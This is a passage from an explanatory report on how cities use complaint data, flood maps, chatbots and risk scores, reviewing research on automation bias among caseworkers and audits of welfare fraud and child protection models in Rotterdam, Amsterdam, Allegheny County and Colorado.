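Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version, which also accounted for the type of problem and its risk, to reports about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. People took an estimated 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a root or pavement problem, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. The gaps between smaller areas were wider, with problems reported three times as fast in some neighbourhoods as in others. Reporting rates tended to be higher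 where more residents were white, had degrees or had higher incomes.

The city's inspections and repairs added to the delay. The most dangerous tree problems took about two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. The parks department, which took part in the study, was considering extra inspections in areas with slow reporting.

The method suits problems that strangers come across separately, such as potholes and fallen trees. It works poorly for bed bugs or a broken boiler, because the people affected live together and may agree on who will call. For heating failures, a city needs other evidence, such as the building data that *Equity in 311 Reporting* used.

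### What a model inherits from complaints

Replacing a complaint map with a model doesn't remove this bias. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) trained models on 9.6 million New York complaints and about a million inspection results. The models could use information from neighbouring areas, on the assumption that a flood in one area often means flooding in the next. The researchers removed inspections that complaints had probably triggered, to keep complaints from influencing the inspection data.

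The model trained only on complaints scored 0.10 at predicting later inspection ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship between predictions and ratings and 1 means a perfect one. The model trained on both complaints and inspections scored 0.53. At predicting future complaints, however, the complaints-only model scored 0.54 and the combined model 0.24. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the complaints-only model as more accurate, but a city that bought it would be sending crews to the people most likely to complain.

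The study compared models only with one another, not with a GIS overlay, so it doesn't show whether a city should replace its maps. But an overlay that counts complaints has the same weakness as the complaints-only model, and inspections can make that weakness worse. If inspectors go mainly where people complain, they find violations mainly there, and the next model trained on those findings rates those areas as worse even if violations are just as common elsewhere.

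A city can limit this by inspecting some places on a schedule or at random, regardless of what residents report. Those inspections would improve both hand-made maps and models. Balachandar and colleagues had inspection data for only five types of problem. For the rest, their model had to assume that people report in a similar way, which may not be true of problems inside the home.

### How to appeal against a flood map

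Residents can contest some official maps without learning how they were made. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the areas with a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Property owners in these areas may pay more for insurance and face limits on building.

Before a new map takes effect, the public has 90 days to appeal or comment. An appeal must include scientific or technical data showing that the map is wrong. After the map takes effect, an owner can request a Letter of Map Amendment. FEMA's *How to Request a Letter of Map Amendment (LOMA)* (2022) acknowledges that the scale of its source maps can put small areas of high ground inside the flood zone by mistake.

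If FEMA expects floodwater to reach 210 feet above sea level and a surveyor finds that the lowest ground touching a house is at 212 feet, the owner has a strong case for removing the house from the flood zone. The owner doesn't need to understand the flood model. In straightforward cases, licensed professionals can submit the measurements online and get a decision within minutes, according to FEMA's *Mapping Information Platform*.

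This works because the decision depends on a measurable fact, and everyone knows in advance what follows from it. A city could treat lead pipe predictions the same way by letting what a dig finds override the score. California's pollution ranking is harder to challenge because no single measurement shows how disadvantaged a tract is. Residents could comment on the state's preliminary 2026 list until 14 August, which gave them some influence over the method, but they had no measurement comparable to a surveyor's reading to support a challenge.

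Flood appeals also favour people who can pay for them. Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, used GIS to compare preliminary flood maps with later versions and found that the revisions removed a net total of more than 20,000 buildings from the flood zones. Changes were more common where homes were more expensive and a larger share of residents were white. This suggests that mistakes on poorer streets are more likely to stay on the map, though it doesn't show that the changes were wrong, since owners of newer homes may have better elevation data.

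The process also mainly corrects mistakes that put houses inside the zone, because their owners have a reason to hire a surveyor. An owner whose house is wrongly left outside saves money by not reporting the mistake. FEMA approves almost 90% of requests, according to the Nelson Institute's *The New Gerrymander*.

PBS reported that FEMA removed 30 buildings at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp in Texas, from the flood zone after appeals between 2013 and 2020. Fifteen were at the older site, which a flood devastated in July 2025, killing 27 campers and counsellors. The buildings would have been there whatever the map showed, but the appeals removed an official warning about them. FEMA has to announce large map changes in local newspapers, and the public can then object, but parents who live in another city are unlikely to see the notice when choosing a camp.

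## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

Flint's crews could check a prediction by digging, and a homeowner can check a flood map by hiring a surveyor. But a caseworker deciding whether to stop a family's rent aid usually has only a file, the software's recommendation and a few minutes. Many laws rely on such caseworkers to catch the software's mistakes. Green doubts that people catch them, and controlled experiments can test whether they do.

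The most useful experiments measure the accuracy of people alone, the software alone, and people who have seen the software's advice. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 700 of 1,000 cases correctly, the software alone gets 850 right, and caseworkers who see its advice get 800 right. A vendor can truthfully report that the software prevents 100 mistakes, even though the city would have made 50 fewer mistakes by using the software without the caseworkers.

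### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

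The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the review shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

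Those experiments appeared before July 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The two reviews' margins of error overlap, so the lower figure doesn't show that combinations of people and AI are getting worse. Only 171 of the newer results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

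Both reviews mix doctors, students and online workers doing very different tasks, so neither average predicts what will happen in a housing office.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

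Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the answers right. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%. Those with the most accurate, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. This last group would have scored 20 points higher by copying every suggestion.

The researchers also looked at 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers:

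| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The fall from 75% to 30% is a rough figure, based on only four easy questions. It is still strong evidence of automation bias, because most caseworkers could answer these questions until a chatbot gave them the wrong answer. They also rejected a lot of good advice on hard questions. The underlying problem was that they couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, and they followed both at about the same rate. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was came to 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match.

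The suggestions saved no time either. The median answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without one.

Because the researchers set the chatbots' accuracy, newer models don't make the results obsolete. A better model would move an office towards the top of the accuracy range they tested, where caseworkers lose more by ignoring advice than by following it. The main weakness is that the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. At work, someone unsure about medical travel could open the policy manual or ask the client for a receipt. Another limitation is that these caseworkers advise applicants, while a government official decides the case.

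Nava, the company that developed the chatbot behind the study, also describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers doing their normal jobs. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot. It puts the average gain in accuracy in the randomised experiment at 40%, which is a relative figure. The average score rose from 49% to 70%, or 21 percentage points.

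### Unemployment claims in Colorado

An experiment with real case files had a different result. In Colorado, when someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker or the employer for more details. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions, and tested it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Eight adjudicators worked through past claims, with the tool one week and without it the next, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

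The tool made no detectable difference to quality and saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. Yet all eight adjudicators called it useful, and the reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. An agency that evaluated the tool only by surveying staff or comparing its drafts with old files would probably have bought it.

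The comparison with old files was misleading because the adjudicators did better work in the trial even without the tool. Reviewers preferred the questions they drafted unaided to the original ones by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the eight adjudicators may have been more expert than their peers, that having no backlog gave them time to think, or that they took more care because they knew they were in a trial. If the backlog is the main reason, hiring more adjudicators might improve the questions as much as software would.

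The trial included only eight adjudicators, and the agency didn't choose them at random. The tool ran on a small open model inside the agency's own system, and much stronger models are now available. The trial measured the quality of the questions, so it can't show whether more claimants would have received the right decision.

### Uneven use of the same score

Reviewers can also apply a score differently to different groups. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and 304 of the participants also saw a risk score.

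Participants who saw the score were more accurate than unaided participants but less accurate than the score alone. They wrongly rated 14.8% of harmless defendants as more likely than not to cause a problem, compared with 17.7% for unaided participants and 10.1% for the score.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far it moved people's estimates:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (score − estimate without it)

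If people estimate a 40% risk unaided, and people who see a score of 60% estimate 50%, the score's influence is 0.5, because 50% is halfway from the unaided estimate to the score. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score in 30% of their estimates for black defendants and 22% of those for white defendants.

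The effect was modest in absolute terms. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. When Green and Chen averaged the results for each defendant, they couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the gap. Some of the unevenness came from double counting. Participants raised their estimates for people with many previous arrests, which the score already included, and black defendants had more arrests on average. A housing inspector could make the same mistake by moving old buildings up a list that already takes age into account.

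Researchers in the Netherlands tested a related problem, selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In three survey experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. But in one, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice.

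The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Civil servants may be fairer than other people, or they may have been on their guard because the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. All three experiments used invented cases, so a biased answer harmed nobody. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to a human expert, but this is compatible with the results from Los Angeles, because they could have trusted both too much.

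### Oversight of a system that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system after learning that it could discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it.

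About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest saw those of a "fair" system that left out both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality, since participants could still override it in favour of the applicants they preferred. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

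The payment scheme makes these results harder to interpret. Participants earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money, and the generic models predicted this more accurately in testing (about 91%, compared with 85% for the fair models). Some participants may have followed the generic system for the bonus. That incentive is realistic for a bank, but a city caseworker doesn't earn more by choosing profitable applicants. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

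EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for oversight that consists of a warning and a free choice, but it did not test a firm rule, such as requiring a second opinion whenever the recommended applicant ranks higher only because of gender.

Scores may also change what people consider important in a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, examined whether a risk score leads people to give less weight to other values. According to a NeurIPS talk abstract, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw scores became more averse to risk. If caseworkers react the same way, even an accurate score for suspected overpayment could make them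 think more about fraud and less about whether a family will lose its home.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Some ways of presenting a score work better than others. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compared several, with 1,156 online participants who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. In the table, 0% means participants did no better than unaided people, and 100% means they matched the score's accuracy.

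| What participants did | Gain for defendants | Gain for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the case and the score together | 46% | 68% |
| Gave an estimate, then saw the score and could revise it | 60% | 82% |
| Saw the case and the score, then learned the outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

Participants did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the score. Part of the benefit came from practice, because participants who repeatedly compared their own estimate with the score made better first estimates later. Giving an estimate first also narrowed the racial gap. When participants saw the score straight away, their departures from it raised estimates for black defendants by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants, compared with 0.6 points when they gave an estimate first.

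Green and Chen also report that the racial gap in the score's influence fell by 81.5%, but this figure is less convincing. For participants who made an estimate before seeing the score, Green and Chen measured influence from that estimate instead of from the unaided group's average, so the measure leaves out any bias already in the estimate.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on people before testing AI models, also reports that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance. The method also gives a city a record of how often the software changed a caseworker's mind and in which direction. However, the caseworker must read the file before seeing the recommendation, so the method will save less time than vendors may promise.

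### Explanations and feedback

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 review, but in their 2026 review they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That result is only an association, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. In Green and Chen's experiments, listing the factors that raised or lowered a score did not improve accuracy. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw how much each characteristic counted and still followed the discriminatory system.

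*Trusting the Tool* suggests a likely reason for the differences. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch, but otherwise they can increase it. A caseworker can do little with an explanation that gives only the word "income", but can check a bank statement if the software names the payment it counted as a wage.

Surprisingly, participants who learned what happened after each case did worse than those who saw only the score. Because each outcome was either yes or no, they moved their estimates towards 0% and 100%. But a 30% risk estimate isn't wrong just because the defendant is never arrested. Feedback about a group of cases, which Green and Chen did not test, would be less misleading. For example, a caseworker could be told that 12 of their last 40 overrides turned out to be correct.

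Information about a system's mistakes may also help. In another experiment, decision makers checked a dashboard more thoroughly after learning about its possible errors, but not after being reminded of their responsibility. This suggests that cities may not get more careful checking by telling caseworkers in the staff manual that they are accountable.

### Written reasons and enough time

Many organisations require staff to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, as with the planned Nevada tool, and the extra work may lead staff to correct fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took more effort.

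*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that reviewers in the highest-stakes cases write a justification for their decision instead of simply approving or rejecting the AI's output. For example, a caseworker who agrees to stop a family's rent aid would have to name the document showing that the family earns too much. The idea is sensible because agreeing with the AI would then take about as much work as disagreeing. However, none of the experiments described here tested it, and caseworkers could start pasting in the same sentence every time. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of overrides by child protection staff. In that research, having to answer to other people reduced automation bias.

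The same review of earlier work found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely more on advice. No experiment described here set a maximum caseload and measured the effect, so a city has no tested limit to copy, but it can estimate a starting limit from the time each case takes. If reading a file and ringing the tenant takes 20 minutes, a caseworker can properly review 24 cases in an eight-hour day. If the software sends 80, each gets six minutes, and the caseworker will probably drop the phone calls first.

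### What a laboratory task leaves out

Green and Chen's participants had little skill at the task. In the experiment that compared ways of presenting scores, about 32% of the defendants had missed court or been arrested again. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have got about 0.78. Participants who saw the algorithm's score got 0.774, and those who made their own estimate first got 0.782. A judge or an experienced caseworker might do much better, or might have bad habits that a beginner lacks. The online workers also saw only the facts that went into the score, plus race and gender, whereas an official can question a person or ask for a missing document. Experiments of this kind therefore probably understate what expertise can add.

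Participants in experiments may pay closer attention than officials do at work. Green and Chen paid participants for accuracy and removed those who failed simple attention checks, but a caseworker with a full inbox gets no bonus for a careful answer, and distracted caseworkers still make decisions. For this reason, Gosciak and colleagues kept inattentive participants in their main results. Almost 37% had failed a demanding check, although their accuracy was not significantly lower than that of the others. The Colorado trial gives the clearest sign that ordinary working conditions matter, because the adjudicators did better than the agency's usual standard before the software helped them.

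One weakness makes reviewers look worse and the other makes them look better, so a city can't correct a laboratory result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

A reviewer reduces errors only if they fix more than they introduce, so a reviewer who improves results can make them worse after the software is upgraded. Suppose software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a caseworker corrects half of those mistakes but also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. The caseworker fixes 50 errors and creates 45, so the total falls from 100 to 95. If a better model is wrong in only 20 cases, the same caseworker, working at the same rates, fixes 10 errors and creates 49, so the total rises from 20 to 59.

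Giving reviewers independent information, such as a tenant's payslips, is the most promising way to improve these numbers. The experiments support this only indirectly, through the finding that people add most where they are better than the AI. None of them gave extra documents to only some reviewers to compare the results. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a city could have software add up the income on the payslips and have the caseworker judge whether the payments are regular.

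The reviewer also needs time to use that information, and feedback from later checks on whether they were right to override or accept the advice. The effect of having authority to override the software is harder to assess, because participants in these experiments could usually reject the advice freely. That authority still matters, because if a department allows 20 overrides a month and the software makes 100 mistakes in that time, even a caseworker who spots every mistake must leave 80 uncorrected.

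Before a city relies on caseworkers to review algorithmic recommendations, it can test how well they do it. It could put closed cases with known correct answers into their normal queues, attach wrong recommendations to some and right ones to the rest, and count how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers correct and how many right ones they change. Running the test on ordinary working days, without announcing which cases are tests, would capture the effects of backlog and distractions that a laboratory leaves out.

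## Audits of risk scores used by welfare and child protection staff

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child protection staff wrong risk scores on some real calls about children, and researchers later checked what the staff had done with them. The county's records, along with audits of welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, are among the most detailed evidence on decision support outside the laboratory.

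In all three places an official makes the formal decision, and the score influences whom officials investigate. An investigation can be hard on people even if it finds nothing. Dutch welfare investigators can visit people's homes, where some investigators reportedly count the toothbrushes. They can also demand bank statements and summon people to meetings.

### How a model learns from past investigations

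To build a fraud model, a city labels each of its past investigations "fraud" or "no fraud" and uses software to find characteristics that separate the two groups. The model then scores new people by how closely they resemble the old cases. But the records cover only people whom someone chose to investigate, and each label records the judgement of whoever closed the case.

A model's risk scores can be wrong even if every case in its training data is labelled correctly, because of how staff chose which cases to investigate. Suppose 10% of women and 10% of men on benefits have broken a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tip-offs, which are right 40% of the time, and 100 men in a sweep of one neighbourhood, where 10% have broken a rule. The records show 40 women and 10 men who broke a rule, so a model trained on them will rate women as four times as likely as men to have done so. In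 *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues warn of this problem in Rotterdam, where the training records mixed random checks with tip-offs and investigations of particular groups.

Random checks in Rotterdam found some irregularity in about 21% of welfare recipients' cases, but around half of the people in the risk model's training records were labelled "fraud". A model trained on those records will tend to give ordinary recipients scores that are too high.

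### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it selected an average of 1,000 people with the highest scores for investigation. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Investigative journalists Braun and colleagues obtained the model from Rotterdam. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left real records in the code behind some charts. This let the journalists make two copies of the data, set one characteristic to a different value in each, and compare the scores. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone was recorded as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as speaking good Dutch. It was also 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. Age affected the scores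 most, although only 52 training records came from people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

This is good evidence that the model treated otherwise identical people differently. It can't show which groups the model wrongly flagged most often, because the city withheld the investigation outcomes. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The city changed the inputs four times, failed to remove the bias it had found, and suspended the model in 2021.

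van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that scrutiny of the model's categories could have revealed such biases before the launch. For language, at least, that seems right. About 20 of the inputs concerned language, and nobody needed to run the model to see that they would track migrant background.

### Fifteen inputs in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried hard to make it fair. Normally a caseworker reviews each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first review and flag fewer people, more accurately. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

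The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their previous benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The designers left out gender, age, nationality and postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates how much each input contributes to the score and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

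An interpretable risk model can show that an applicant's four previous addresses raised the score, but not whether people with many addresses deserve more suspicion. How it scores them depends on the cases it was trained on. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

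### Four ways to compare the errors

Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam audit, asked Amsterdam for its code and data in January 2023. The city shared the code and the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. The audit relies on those counts being accurate, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

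The figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate that it wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

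The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure will widen it on another. The labels came from human judgements, so bias may account for part of the difference between the groups.

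Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The aim is reasonable, but the measure understates the problem for honest applicants. By that measure, the burden on non-Dutch applicants was 1.3 times that on Dutch applicants, while among people with nothing to investigate, the ratio was 1.7.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which is rarely done. Unlike the model, caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more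 often than non-Dutch applicants, and they also wrongly flagged women more often than men.

The data scientists then tried to correct the bias by changing how much each training record counted. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western records and 45 of 100 Western ones have the label "investigation-worthy". If each of those 60 counts as 0.875 of a record and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, the weighted share falls to 52.5%. Weighting the Western records in the opposite direction raises their share to 52.5% too, so the model no longer learns that non-Western applicants are riskier on average.

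In tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, based on the city's figures. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had already asked the city to stop.

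Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The direction of the bias had also changed:

| Who or what chose the cases | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
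| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Most of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but most real applications don't deserve that label, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and led to the excess of flags. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. The weights may have corrected for a pattern in the old records that was weaker among the new applicants.

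Chance may also have contributed. For example, if the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men, the difference would be 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The same percentage gap would be less likely to arise by chance if there were more wrongful flags. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and a larger sample could have helped to show whether the gap was due to chance.

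Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying it would have been very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Stopping was sensible even if the bias was partly due to chance, because the model wasn't achieving its main purpose of fewer and better investigations. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose errors, according to its own analysis, affected women and Dutch nationals more. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

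### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based largely on the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. Staff investigate the highest-scoring reports by default and need a supervisor's approval to dismiss them.

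Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a history of contact with services could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked for investigation by default, but only 57% of those marked in error, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a marked call.

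Staff were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems.

These results are much more encouraging than those of the Los Angeles chatbot experiment, perhaps because Allegheny's staff could check the scores against the allegation they heard and the family's original records. They had also learned to screen calls before the software arrived, so newer staff might not do as well. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence of how staff would cope with a model that was badly wrong about everyone.

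### Two comparisons of racial disparity

About half of the children in Allegheny County's calls are Black, compared with 13.5% of the county's residents. Researchers seem to disagree about whether the tool worsens this disparity, mostly because they compare the tool with different things.

Cheng and colleagues compared staff who used the tool with a hypothetical system that investigated every call the tool rated as high risk. After the county sent them corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool sent them to 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

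The corrected data also reversed the result on accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original paper, but 2 points less accurate in the new analysis. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. The comparison of racial gaps also has a weakness. More children of both races would be investigated under the hypothetical system than staff investigated, and a stricter cut-off would have changed the gap.

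Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions made before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, calls involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls involving white children. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home fell by roughly half. Two of the three researchers belonged to the team that built the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

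Both findings can be true, because the scores on their own may be more unequal than staff decisions and still help staff notice high-risk white children they used to miss. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted dismissed calls where a child entered foster care within six months. Such calls fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of calls involving white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children.

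The improvement may be fragile, though. The overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced, then widened again. It stayed narrower among the highest-scoring calls, where investigation is the default, so the default rule may have done more than the score to narrow it. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, which cover a shorter period, the gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after it.

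All these studies also measure a model's success partly by whether a child was later removed from home. Officials and courts decide on removals, so if they are too quick to remove Black children, a model that predicts their decisions will look accurate.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county that used hospital records and randomly assigned families so that staff could see a risk score for some and not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five people discussed each report and could ignore the score.

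Children whose families had been assigned a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068), but a broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also improved (*p* = 0.046). The teams did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate within each range of scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that a quick summary of a family's past left the teams freer to discuss what had changed.

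This trial is the strongest evidence here that a score can help people make better decisions, because it measured what happened to children rather than whether staff agreed with a model. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score also did better than the score would have done alone, but they simulated that comparison because the law did not allow the county to automate the decision. Only 170 of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about race. The trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who have a stake in such tools.

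The teams' independence fits the findings of *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), which drew on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on a family's history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. A city that buys such a tool should therefore not expect it to change its decisions greatly.

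### New York's hidden score

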